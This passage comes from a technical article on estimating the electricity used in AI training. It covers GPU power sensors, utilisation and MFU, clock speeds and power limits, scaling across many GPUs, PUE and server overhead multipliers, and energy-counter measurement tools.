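One likely reason is that utilisation had room to vary. At batch size 1, the NVIDIA cards had a kernel running only 40 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for large batches.

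The MI210 showed 100 per cent utilisation at every batch size because AMD's counter registers only whether the GPU is active. Its average power, however, roughly doubled, from 72 watts at batch size 1 to 148 watts at batch size 128.

By contrast, the L4 averaged 63 watts at batch size 1 and 70 watts at batch size 128, so there was little variation to explain. R² was low, but the average error was the smallest of all because any guess in the high sixties would have been nearly right.

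A line relating power to MFU on one GPU does not work for another. A rise of 10 percentage points in MFU added about 45 watts on the A100 but only 12 on the MI210. MFU is a percentage of each chip's peak, so the same MFU means different amounts of arithmetic on different chips.

Fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size reduced the average error from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. However, Enskat and Wiesner calculated this error on the same runs they used to fit the lines. Each line was also fitted to at most six points, from three models and two text lengths, and text length made no measurable difference. A straight line will often fit so few points closely, so the error for a new model could be much larger.

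The runs also involved no communication between GPUs and used an older, unfused form of attention. Enskat and Wiesner expect the straight-line relationship to hold with fused kernels, but a simulator of a whole cluster would have to model communication separately.

### Energy per useful operation

Predicting a GPU's power is a different task from predicting how much energy it needs per unit of work. The same benchmark shows how much the two can differ. The last column below, calculated from the others, compares the energy per useful operation at batch sizes 1 and 128.

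| GPU | Power, batch 1 | Power, batch 128 | MFU, batch 1 | MFU, batch 128 | Energy per useful operation at batch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 189 W | 307 W | 0.4% | 28.1% | about 43 times higher |
| L40 | 200 W | 315 W | 0.4% | 31.8% | about 50 times higher |
| L4 | 63 W | 70 W | 0.5% | 22.3% | about 40 times higher |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | 111 W | 201 W | 0.8% | 35.5% | about 25 times higher |
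| RTX 4070 Ti | 97 W | 169 W | 0.3% | 14.9% | about 29 times higher |
| MI210 | 72 W | 148 W | 1.2% | 44.3% | about 18 times higher |

On the A100, power rose 1.62-fold between the two batch sizes, while the rate of useful arithmetic rose about 70-fold:

(28.1 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (307 ÷ 189) ≈ 43

This ratio is approximate because the figures are averages over different models, number formats and text lengths. They are also rounded: an MFU of "0.4 per cent" could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45, which alone puts the ratio between 38 and 49. Even so, the A100 was doing less than 2 per cent of its large-batch work while drawing 62 per cent of its large-batch power, and someone watching only the power reading might assume that it was doing about 62 per cent of the work.

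Enskat and Wiesner attribute the low MFU at batch size 1 to memory-bound work. Gaps between kernels probably also contributed, since the NVIDIA cards had no kernel running about half the time.

The earlier formula from Özcan and colleagues is also inaccurate at low MFU. It puts an A100's idle draw at 100 watts and adds up to 300 watts as MFU rises. At 28.1 per cent MFU it gives about 316 watts, close to the measured 307. At 0.4 per cent it gives about 111 watts, but the A100 drew 189. The formula was meant for text generation, so this is not a strict test, but it suggests that a GPU doing very little arithmetic can draw far more than its idle power.

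*TokenJoule* (2026) describes a model that predicts the energy of a whole training step from the energy characteristics of individual hardware components. Across 27 training runs on up to eight A100s, its predictions differed from the measured energy by an average of 3.0 per cent. The model must estimate both how long the step takes and how much power the GPUs draw, and its average error for time was 4.3 per cent.

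### Static power and waiting

A GPU draws part of its power regardless of how much work it does. *Kareus* divides the total into static power, which the chip draws whenever it is on and ready, and dynamic power, which it uses for arithmetic and moving data. Static power includes leakage, a small current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching.

The paper gives both parts for one training step of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s. The last column is total energy divided by time and by the number of GPUs.

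| Method | Time | Static energy | Dynamic energy | Total energy | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.60 s | 5,372 J | 21,374 J | 26,745 J | 298 W |
| More overlap of arithmetic and communication | 5.31 s | 5,096 J | 21,445 J | 26,541 J | 312 W |
| Lower clocks for work that can finish later | 5.60 s | 5,374 J | 19,531 J | 24,905 J | 278 W |

Static energy makes up a fifth of the total in the standard version. More overlap shortens the step, which reduces static energy. Average power rises by 5 per cent, but the step uses slightly less energy. Lower clocks reduce both power and energy by 7 per cent because the step takes no longer. All three versions process the same text, but the version with more overlap has the highest average power, while the standard version uses the most energy.

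Lei and colleagues left a program loaded but inactive on a GPU for up to 2,048 seconds to see whether the GPU would eventually lower its power draw. Its clock and power stayed high throughout. The researchers suggest that the power controls keep both high so that the GPU can respond quickly when work resumes.

Another test used eight GPUs that were answering requests rather than training a model. Concentrating the requests on fewer GPUs cut total energy to 56 per cent of its previous level, although average SM utilisation hardly changed. Responses became slower, with 95th-percentile latency rising by at least 80 per cent.

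In training, one slow GPU can keep all the others waiting. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) say in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* that a GPU with a stalled kernel uses nearly as much energy as one doing useful work. But in the Samsung SDS deadlock, power fell to about a fifth of its level during arithmetic. The power a stalled GPU draws evidently depends on what it is waiting for and how the kernel waits.

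Braga and colleagues built a system that slows the faster GPUs so that they finish at the same time as the slowest one. In tests with uneven workloads, this improved energy efficiency by up to 24 per cent and lengthened training by no more than 6 per cent. Power fell because the faster GPUs used less energy running slowly than they would have used finishing early and waiting.

### Clock speed and voltage

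A chip's dynamic power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. *Kareus* reports that on NVIDIA GPUs, voltage rises roughly in proportion to clock speed over part of the range, so dynamic power in that part grows with about the cube of clock speed.

For a compute-bound job, running time is inversely proportional to clock speed. Halving the clock speed therefore doubles the running time, but it cuts dynamic power to an eighth, so the job uses a quarter as much dynamic energy. Static energy doubles because the GPU is on for twice as long. Below some clock speed, the extra static energy exceeds the dynamic energy saved.

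Suppose a job draws 240 watts of dynamic power and 60 watts of static power at full speed, close to the A100 averages in *Kareus*. The simple model gives:

| Clock speed | Power | Running time | Energy for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 W | 1.0 | 100% |
| 80% | 183 W | 1.25 | 76% |
| 50% | 90 W | 2.0 | 60% |
| 30% | 66 W | 3.3 | 74% |

The job uses about the same energy at 30 per cent of full speed as at 80 per cent, although the power readings differ almost threefold. Real GPUs save less than this, partly because voltage stops falling at low clock speeds and the memory keeps running at its own speed.

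Braga and colleagues measured the effect by training Llama 3 8B on four A100s at different clock speeds, up to the maximum of 1,410 MHz. Energy use was lowest at 1,170 MHz, where the GPUs used 22 per cent less than at full speed and training took 18 per cent longer. At 1,290 MHz, they used 9 per cent less energy and took 5 per cent longer. Braga and colleagues consider 1,290 MHz the best compromise because, they say, it minimises energy multiplied by time. But by their rounded percentages, that product is lower at 1,170 MHz (0.92 of the full-speed value) than at 1,290 MHz (0.96).

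Gray (2024), in *Energy and Power Efficiency for Applications on the Latest NVIDIA Technology*, reported similar tests on an H100 with several scientific programs and a language model generating text. GPU energy was lowest at around 1,200 MHz, well below the maximum of 1,980 MHz, and the average saving was 27.3 per cent. But the rest of the server and data centre also draws power, and does so for longer when the GPU runs slowly. Once Gray added an estimate of that power, the saving fell to 8.1 per cent with liquid cooling and 3.6 per cent with air cooling.

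Slowing one part of a job can also make other GPUs draw power for longer while they wait for it. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this happens in reinforcement learning, for example, when one phase is slowed.

### Power limits

An operator can set a power limit, or cap, instead of a clock speed, and the GPU's clock then adjusts automatically. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, measured training speed for Llama 3 8B under several limits. The table compares each result with the same GPU at a 700-watt limit. The energy figures assume that the GPU draws its full limit, which may overstate its energy use at the 700-watt setting.

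| Power limit | H100 speed | H100 energy per token | H200 speed | H200 energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 32% | 89% | 26% | 109% |
| 400 W | 82% | 70% | 65% | 87% |
| 700 W | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the H100's power limit from 700 to 400 watts saves about 30 per cent of the energy per token and reduces speed by 18 per cent. Lowering it to 200 watts loses most of that saving. The H200 is slower and uses more energy per token at 200 watts than at 700. In the Erlangen study, which also measured power directly, the H100 trained most efficiently at 400 watts, but the best limit varied with the model and the GPU.

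The table uses ratios because the original token rates cannot be right as labelled. The study lists 30,271 tokens per second for each H100 at 700 watts. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that would require about 1,450 trillion FLOP/s, above the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. The rates are probably totals for the four GPUs in a server, which would not affect the comparison between power limits.

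*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of language models, in 131 runs on up to 32 H200s with power limits between 200 and 700 watts. Each job's score is the percentage fall in power divided by the percentage fall in throughput, averaged over the limits. A score of 1 means that throughput falls by the same percentage as power, and a score of 2 means that it falls by half that percentage.

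Scores ranged from 1.10 to 2.67. The median was 1.27 for dense models, 1.43 for pretraining mixture-of-experts models and 2.10 for fine-tuning them. At a score of 1.27, cutting power by 30 per cent reduces speed by about 24 per cent and energy per token by about 8 per cent. At 2.10, the same cut reduces speed by about 14 per cent and energy per token by about 18 per cent.

A power limit slows some jobs more than others, mainly because the H200 slows its SMs but leaves the memory clock almost unchanged. Memory-bound work therefore loses less speed than compute-bound work. Two jobs that draw the same power before the limit may slow by quite different amounts under it.

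Setting a GPU's clock speed directly usually saves more energy than setting a power limit, according to *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026). A power limit mainly affects jobs that draw a lot of power, and it does nothing for a job that already stays below it, even if a lower clock speed would save energy.

### Spreading training over more GPUs

Lowering the GPU's clock a little reduces both power and energy per token. Power also falls when the GPU waits for communication, but energy per token rises. A drop in power therefore doesn't show whether training is using more or less energy per token.

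Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on H100s. They sharded the model states across the GPUs and gave each GPU the same amount of text per step, regardless of how many GPUs they used.

With 2,048 GPUs instead of 128, each GPU processed 37 per cent fewer tokens per second. Exchanging weights and gradients took longer in the larger group, and there was not enough arithmetic to hide the delay. Average power fell by only 6 per cent, from 658 to 620 watts. The change in energy per token is:

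(620 ÷ 658) ÷ (1 − 0.372) ≈ 1.5

The larger cluster had 16 times as many GPUs but trained only about ten times as fast. It used about 50 per cent more GPU energy for the same text, even though the number of operations per token was the same.

Fernandez and colleagues then added tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among a few GPUs. This shrank the groups of GPUs that exchange weights. On 2,048 GPUs, throughput rose by 52.6 per cent and each GPU drew about 30 watts more. If power rose from 620 to 650 watts, energy per token fell by about 31 per cent even though measured power rose.

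Too much tensor parallelism has the opposite effect, because the GPUs have to exchange results within every layer. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that setups relying heavily on tensor parallelism drew less power but spent much more time communicating. Setups that gave different layers to different GPUs generally ran more efficiently, with higher peaks in power. In both studies, the GPUs that drew less power were doing less arithmetic and more communication.

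Go and colleagues also compared 64 H100s with 32 H200s, which have the same 700-watt limit but more memory. The H100s were generally faster and used less energy for smaller, compute-bound models such as Llama 3 70B. For GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, one arrangement ran faster and used less energy per token on the 32 H200s, because more of the communication stayed inside each server.

Small details of how a GPU handles communication can also change the energy needed for the same work. *Kareus* tested one attention layer on four A100s, varying the number of SMs that each GPU reserved for communication. With two SMs, communication took longer than the arithmetic, so the other 106 were left idle once the arithmetic finished. With 20, communication took capacity from the arithmetic. Four SMs used the least energy at full clock speed, and the best schedule used 24 per cent less energy than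 the standard one. Across all the schedules and clock speeds in the paper's case studies, time and energy for the same work varied by up to 3.29 times.

Adding GPUs can raise energy use only slightly. In the ResNet50 runs described earlier, Huber and colleagues saw it rise by only 15 per cent between 1 and 256 GPUs. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that moving from one GPU to several raised total energy in every arrangement tested, even though the jobs finished much sooner. At the same number of GPUs, splitting the model's stored data typically used less energy than tensor parallelism, and the gap was larger with four GPUs. In the runs on 2,048 H100s, however, adding tensor parallelism saved energy, so the most efficient arrangement for a small job may be a poor choice for a large one.

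## What electricity does the GPU's own sensor miss?

A GPU's power sensor measures only the electricity that enters the GPU board. It misses what the server's processors, main memory, network cards and fans use, as well as the switches that connect servers to each other and to storage. It also misses the electricity that the data centre uses to remove heat and loses between the grid and the racks. Together, these can add up to more electricity than the GPUs use.

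### Four layers and their meters

Each layer in the table includes the ones above it.

| Layer | What it adds | Instrument that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boards | GPU chips and their memory | NVML and nvidia-smi |
| Servers | Processors, main memory, network cards, drives, fans, losses in the power supplies | The server's management controller, or a meter in the rack |
| All computing equipment | Network switches, storage, management servers | Meters on every rack, or on the panels that feed them |
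| Whole facility | Cooling, lighting, losses in transformers and backup power | The meter at the grid connection |

Software can measure some parts of a server separately. Intel processors record cumulative energy use, which programs can read through an interface called RAPL. On Intel servers, RAPL covers the processor and can also cover the main memory. *HPC HW Power Monitoring*, a guide to measurement tools for supercomputers, reports that AMD's version covers only the processor and puts RAPL's typical error at 5 to 10 per cent.

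Adding RAPL readings to the GPU's still leaves out the network cards, fans and power supplies. If a server draws 8 kW from the socket and its power supplies are 94 per cent efficient, they lose 480 watts as heat.

Measuring power for the whole server avoids these gaps. Many servers have a management controller that reports total power through a standard interface called IPMI. The rack's power distribution unit (PDU), essentially a large power strip with a meter, can measure the same total from outside the server.

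Meters further from the GPU can also give conflicting readings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The power supplies in the racks consistently overestimate rack power, so Meta corrects their readings using sensors in the electrical panels, each of which feeds several racks.

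### The Brookhaven measurements

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server had AMD processors, 1.5 terabytes of main memory and a rated maximum power of 10.2 kW. The researchers recorded its total power every minute from the rack's power distribution unit. This total included the server's fans but not the rack's water-cooled rear door, which was powered separately.

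The researchers trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, with two batch sizes. They then fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The paper calls this run "Llama2-13b" after LLaVA's language model, the only part they trained. For comparison, they ran stress tests on the GPUs alone and on the GPUs and CPUs together.

| Test | GPU utilisation | Median server power | Duration | Energy |
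|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 kW | – | – |
| ResNet-152, batches of 512 | 36% | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| ResNet-152, batches of 4,096 | 77% | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| LLaVA fine-tuning | 93% | 7.92 kW | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| GPU stress test | 100% | 7.97 kW | 1 hour | 8 kWh |
| GPU and processor stress test | 100% | 8.43 kW | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

Power peaked at 8.42 kW during fine-tuning and 8.48 kW during the combined stress test, still 17 per cent below the rating. Using the rating to estimate the energy of the fine-tuning run would give 82 kWh instead of 62 kWh.

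The two ResNet runs went through the same images the same number of times, but the run with small batches used four times as much energy. It took 21.5 hours longer, and an idle server would have used 40 kWh in that time, which is more than 40 per cent of the difference in energy.

The published results include the server's total power but not the GPUs' average power. Eight H100s at their 700-watt limit draw 5.6 kW, so the rest of the server must have drawn at least 2.3 kW during fine-tuning. If the GPUs averaged 650 watts, they drew 5.2 kW and everything else drew 2.7 kW, so the server used 1.52 times as much electricity as its GPUs.

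That ratio is much higher when the server is idle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports 72.5 watts for an idle H100, close to Vadari's figure. Eight such GPUs would draw 0.58 kW of the Brookhaven server's 1.86 kW idle power, leaving 1.28 kW for everything else and giving a ratio of 3.2. Between idling and training, GPU power would rise about ninefold, while the other components' power would only double.

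Fans probably account for some of that increase. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model on the Brookhaven data. They note that a variable-speed fan's power depends on the cube of its speed. Slowing a fan to 80 per cent of full speed therefore cuts its power by about half.

### Power usage effectiveness

Data centre operators usually describe the electricity used outside the computing equipment with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

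PUE = electricity used by the whole facility ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

If a facility uses 12 million kWh in a year and its computing equipment uses 10 million of that, its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.2. For every kilowatt-hour the equipment uses, cooling, power distribution and other services use another 0.2 kWh on average. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that these services used no electricity.

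The boundary between computing and cooling is partly arbitrary. Newkirk and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's DGX servers contain 12 fan modules, whose electricity passes through the same meter as the processors'. PUE therefore counts the fans' electricity as computing, even though they cool the servers.

This can make a more efficient cooling system look worse. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by air and the other mainly by liquid. The liquid-cooled server had four fans instead of eight and drew 1 to 1.5 kW less while training models. The servers had different processors, which may account for some of the gap.

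Suppose an air-cooled server draws 8 kW and the facility uses another 1.6 kW to support it, for a PUE of 1.20. Liquid cooling lowers the server's draw to 6.8 kW, while the facility still uses another 1.6 kW. Total power falls from 9.6 to 8.4 kW, but PUE rises to 1.24.

PUE is also usually an annual average, so it can be wrong for a run of only a few weeks. At Meta's data centre, cooling power rose in summer and for short periods exceeded the planners' expectations. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organisation that tracks AI computing, specialised AI data centres in the United States had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centres.

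PUE doesn't measure whether the computing equipment is doing useful work. A data centre's PUE could be 1.2 whether a model trains at 20 or 40 per cent MFU. Even the deadlocked GPUs at Samsung SDS counted as computing equipment. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the European think tank interface, criticises European monitoring for focusing on PUE and total electricity while ignoring how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

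Multiplying GPU energy by PUE leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the computing equipment, because PUE is meant to multiply the electricity of all the computing equipment. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) say in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that earlier studies made this calculation. In their own accounts for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, they included the missing electricity by multiplying measured GPU power by 1.74 before applying a PUE of 1.2.

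### Where the factor of 1.74 comes from

The factor comes from Epoch AI, which calculated it as the product of two ratios:

1.53 (servers ÷ GPUs) × 1.14 (all computing equipment ÷ servers) = 1.74

The first ratio adds the CPUs, the links between GPUs and the other parts of a server. Epoch AI took it from the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. The second also adds management computers, switches between servers and similar equipment, based on NVIDIA's reference design for a cluster of these racks. The second ratio equals the average PUE for AI data centres given above, but it measures something different.

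Both ratios describe equipment at peak load and come from specifications, not measurements. The specifications also differ. If each GPU is rated at 1,200 watts, a ratio of 1.53 implies a rack power of 132 kW, but *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) gives NVIDIA's figure for the rack as 120 kW, which would lower the ratio to 1.39.

Morrison and colleagues applied the factor to servers with eight H100s, which are built differently from a GB200 rack. The Brookhaven server gives some idea of how well the factor fits H100 servers, but this depends on the GPUs' average power, which is unknown. The last column assumes that Epoch AI's 1.14 is right for the rest of the computing equipment.

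| Assumed power per GPU | Eight GPUs | Server ÷ GPUs | All computing equipment ÷ GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 4.8 kW | 1.65 | 1.88 |
| 650 W | 5.2 kW | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 700 W | 5.6 kW | 1.41 | 1.61 |

The match at 650 watts is encouraging, but 650 watts is an assumption and this is only one server. The ratio of rated powers fits less well. Dividing the server's 10.2 kW rating by 5.6 kW for its GPUs gives 1.82, the factor Epoch AI uses in *Estimation*. This is higher than any server ratio in the table, because the server never came close to its rated power.

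Measurements from a larger system suggest that 1.74 may be somewhat high. Newkirk and colleagues analysed a benchmark run in which 64 servers, each with eight H100s, trained a model the size of GPT-3. Average power was 7.67 kW per server, including an estimated share of the network's power. If the GPUs averaged 650 watts each, the ratio of this total to GPU power was 1.47. For the ratio to reach 1.74, the GPUs would have had to average about 550 watts, which is possible because the run lasted less than an hour and its average includes periods of lower activity. The 7.67 kW figure also leaves out storage and management servers.

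A single multiplier is least accurate when the GPUs draw little power. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the GPUs that updated the model drew 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for text from other GPUs. Multiplying 130 watts by 1.74 gives 226 watts per GPU for all the computing equipment. The idle Brookhaven server alone drew 232 watts per GPU, so the true figure for Olmo 3 was probably higher than 226 watts.

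Meta's planners estimate the power needed per GPU by adding fixed amounts to the GPU's power limit instead of multiplying it. One amount covers a share of the rack's processors, fans and network cards, and the other covers the cluster network. This keeps the estimated overhead from shrinking along with GPU power, but it misses the extra electricity that fans and processors use under load.

### Does PUE count anything twice?

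Multiplying GPU energy by 1.74 and then by PUE shouldn't count anything twice if both factors are based on the same definition of computing equipment. The 1.74 includes server fans and server power supplies, and PUE adds the cooling plant, transformers and backup power.

That line is harder to draw in newer designs. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) describes racks in which several servers share power supplies and cooling. If the operator's meter for computing equipment sits after the shared power supplies, PUE already includes their losses, and a server factor that also includes them counts them twice. At Meta, each GPU rack has two racks of cooling equipment beside it, and the operator could reasonably assign their electricity to either side of that line.

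The same losses can also be counted twice. In an example with 2,500 servers running for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues assume 7.3 kW per server, a PUE of 1.1, and a further 10 per cent for power conversion and switching losses in the facility. But their definition of PUE already includes losses from power distribution. The servers would use 39.4 million kWh, or 43.4 million after applying PUE alone, but the reported total is 49.0 million.

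The right multiplier depends on which meter supplied the reading. With Epoch AI's ratios and a PUE of 1.2, the options are:

| Energy already measured | Multiply by | To include |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boards | 1.74 × 1.2 = 2.09 | The rest of the servers, other computing equipment, the facility |
| Whole servers | 1.14 × 1.2 = 1.37 | Other computing equipment, the facility |
| All computing equipment | 1.2 | The facility |

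Epoch AI also publishes a total of 2.44, which already includes a "peak PUE" of 1.4. Multiplying that total by a data centre's own PUE would count the facility's overhead electricity twice. The peak PUE describes a data centre at maximum load, so it is better suited to planning the grid connection than to estimating a run's energy.

### From GPU-hours to facility energy

Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 59,000 H100-hours at 40 per cent MFU. An average of 650 watts per GPU is a reasonable assumption. Fernandez and colleagues measured 658 watts per GPU on 128 H100s, and dividing the energy by the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues report for pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model also gives about 650 watts.

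| Layer | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boards | 59,000 hours × 0.65 kW | 38,000 kWh |
| All computing equipment | × 1.74 | 67,000 kWh |
| Whole facility | × 1.2 | 80,000 kWh |

The GPU sensors would therefore record slightly less than half the electricity. Multiplying their total by PUE alone would give 46,000 kWh, which is more than 40 per cent too low if the other factors are right. By comparison, a sensor that reads 5 per cent low would miss about 2,000 kWh at the GPUs.

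The Brookhaven data provide a check that doesn't depend on the GPUs' power. With eight GPUs in each server, 59,000 GPU-hours are 7,375 server-hours. At 7.92 kW per server, that would be 58,400 kWh, and multiplying by 1.14 and 1.2 again gives about 80,000 kWh. The 64-server benchmark's figure of 7.67 kW per server already includes the network, so multiplying by 1.2 alone gives a lower total of 68,000 kWh.

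The choice of data centre matters about as much. With the factor of 1.74, the total is about 73,000 kWh at a PUE of 1.1 and about 93,000 kWh at a PUE of 1.4.

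## How should the energy of a training run be measured?

Many GPUs keep a running total of the energy they use. A program can read this total at the start and end of a run and subtract the first reading from the second, which avoids most of the timing problems of power readings. A meter on the server or rack can also measure the electricity that the GPU's sensor misses.

### The energy counter

The NVML function `nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption` returns the running total. NVIDIA's documentation page *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* defines this as the GPU's energy use in millijoules since the driver last loaded. If an H100's counter rises from 41.25 billion to 43.59 billion millijoules, the GPU has used 2.34 million joules, or 0.65 kWh, the same as drawing 650 watts for an hour.

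For a job on several GPUs, the total energy is the sum of the differences between each GPU's first and final counter readings. According to NVIDIA's *core.energy_monitor*, the energy monitor in its Megatron training library can automatically record the energy of each training iteration and sum it across all the GPUs. The CPU launches kernels on the GPU and continues without waiting for them, so a program that reads the counter itself has to wait for the GPU to finish before taking the final reading.

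The energy counter resets to zero when the driver reloads, for example after a reboot. If a server restarts halfway through a run, subtracting the first reading from the last gives a meaningless figure. Recording the counter once a minute and adding up the differences between resets loses at most about a minute of data per reset.

Frequent logging also protects against overflow in the energy counter. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes the counter as a 32-bit number that periodically wraps around to zero, but also says that it doesn't wrap with modern drivers. At 700 watts, a 32-bit count of millijoules would wrap after 1.7 hours. NVIDIA's function returns a 64-bit number, which would take hundreds of thousands of years to wrap.

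According to the documentation of PETSc, a scientific computing library, newer GPUs refresh the energy reading every 20 to 100 milliseconds. A GPU drawing 700 watts uses 70 joules in 100 milliseconds, so the delay matters only for very short measurements.

The safest way to find out whether a GPU has the counter is to call the function on that card, because sources disagree about which cards have it. The documentation of pyJoules, a Python library for measuring energy, lists only the Volta generation. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of reusing training data, found the counter on the newer T4 and L4 and on a server edition of a Blackwell card, but not on an A40 or RTX 3090. The list of fields in nvidia-smi wrongly suggested that the Blackwell card had no counter. The study concludes that data-centre cards have the counter and workstation and consumer cards don't,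 but NVIDIA sells the A40 for data centres, and users have read the counter on the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card.

There is little direct evidence on the counter's accuracy. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that naive use of the counter is unreliable on the A100 and H100 because their sensors' readings have gaps. But this warning rests on the tests of more than 70 GPUs described earlier from *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023). Those tests concerned power readings, and it is unclear whether the counter has the same gaps. *Minibatch persistency* treats the counter as exact because the hardware does the adding up, but does not compare it with an external meter for the cards it used. The counter probably shares the calibration error of the power reading, since both presumably depend on the same resistors.

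A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported a much larger discrepancy in *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*. An idle RTX 6000 Ada showed a steady 32 watts, which should add 160 joules every five seconds, but the counter rose by only 70 to 100 joules. Another user saw much the same, and nobody in the thread explained it. Both cards were idle, so these reports are weak evidence about accuracy under load. You can check your card by running a steady load for a few minutes and comparing the counter's increase with the average power multiplied by the time.

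### Adding up power readings

Without a counter, a program has to read the power repeatedly and add up the energy between readings. The usual formula takes the average of each pair of neighbouring readings and multiplies it by the time between them:

E ≈ Σ ½ (Pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁) × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

Suppose a program reads 600 watts at the start, 600 watts after one second and 200 watts after five seconds. The formula gives 600 joules for the first second and 1,600 for the next four, or 2,200 in all. Using one-second intervals throughout would give 1,000 joules, so every reading needs an accurate timestamp.

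Late readings are common. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image classifiers on an H100 and set a program to query nvidia-smi ten times a second. In 39 per cent of epochs (passes through the dataset), the program recorded ten or fewer readings. These epochs lasted 11.8 seconds on average, so the program should have recorded an average of about 118 readings per epoch.

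The resulting energy figures correlated at only 0.64 with a calibrated external meter for single epochs, but at 0.99 for complete training runs. Reading NVML directly, without nvidia-smi, raised the correlation for single epochs to 0.99. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct total. For complete runs on one GPU, the nvidia-smi figures were typically about 8 watt-hours too low, on runs that typically used 67.

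The counter is usually the better choice for totals, while power readings show how the draw changed during the run. Logging both allows a cross-check. *Minibatch persistency* records the method next to every energy figure: the counter, a sum of power readings, or none. Its software rejects zero as a measurement, because a failed sensor that reported zero would make a run look extremely efficient.

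### What measurement software reads and assumes

Zeus is an open-source library for measuring and reducing the energy of training. In a PyTorch example, a program opens one measurement window for the whole run and another for each epoch, and Zeus reports the time and energy of each. On Volta and newer GPUs, Zeus reads the energy counter only at the start and end of a window, according to *energy measurement*, a page in the documentation of another tool, llenergymeasure. Version 0.10.0 added CPU and memory energy measurement through RAPL, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Zeus*.

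CarbonTracker reads GPU power through NVML and processor energy through RAPL, according to *Small is Sufficient* (2025). *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of such tools, adds that the tool covers main memory and uses PUE and the local grid's carbon intensity to estimate emissions. CarbonTracker can also predict the energy of a whole run from its first epochs, which works best if the later epochs resemble the early ones.

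CodeCarbon combines measurements with assumptions. Kocher and colleagues give its formula as:

energy = (GPU energy + processor energy + estimated memory energy) × PUE

CodeCarbon takes its GPU figure from NVML and its processor figure from RAPL. For memory, the version tested assumed 3 watts for every 8 GB installed. By default, CodeCarbon takes a measurement every 15 seconds.

Slurm, the program that schedules jobs on many research clusters, can record a job's energy along with its running time. Where the energy readings come from depends on how the administrators configure Slurm. On Cray systems, for instance, it can use counters that cover a whole node (one server in the cluster). Ordinary users can also read these counters directly, according to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025). A program can read a separate "freshness" counter before and after reading the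 energy counters to check that the data did not change in between.

| Software | What it reads | What it estimates | If a sensor is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | GPU energy counter; processor and memory through RAPL | Nothing in its basic measurements | Adds up power readings on older GPUs; leaves out processors and memory it cannot read |
| CarbonTracker | GPU power; processor and memory through RAPL | Facility overhead, emissions, the rest of the run | Leaves out the component, unless the user supplies a figure |
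| CodeCarbon | GPU through NVML; processor through RAPL | Memory, facility overhead, emissions | Estimates processor power from the model's rated power |
| Slurm | RAPL, GPU sensors, the server's management controller or Cray counters | Nothing | Reports zero or leaves the field empty |

A program needs to read RAPL's counters regularly because they typically wrap around every 60 to 100 seconds, according to *HPC HW Power Monitoring*. If it reads them only at the start and end of a long run, it will miss most of the energy.

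Node-level energy figures, such as those Slurm can collect, include the energy used by other jobs on the same server. On a shared cluster, *Minibatch persistency* found that the management controller overstated one job's energy about 11-fold. Subtracting idle power did not fix the error, because other jobs were using the remaining GPUs.

On another cluster, where the job had a server to itself, the server used 210.9 kJ, of which the one active GPU used 54.5 kJ. The rest went to seven idle GPUs, the processors and the fans. Starting the job raised the server's power draw by 349 watts and the active GPU's by 270 watts, so the job added about 80 watts outside that GPU.

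### Checks against external meters

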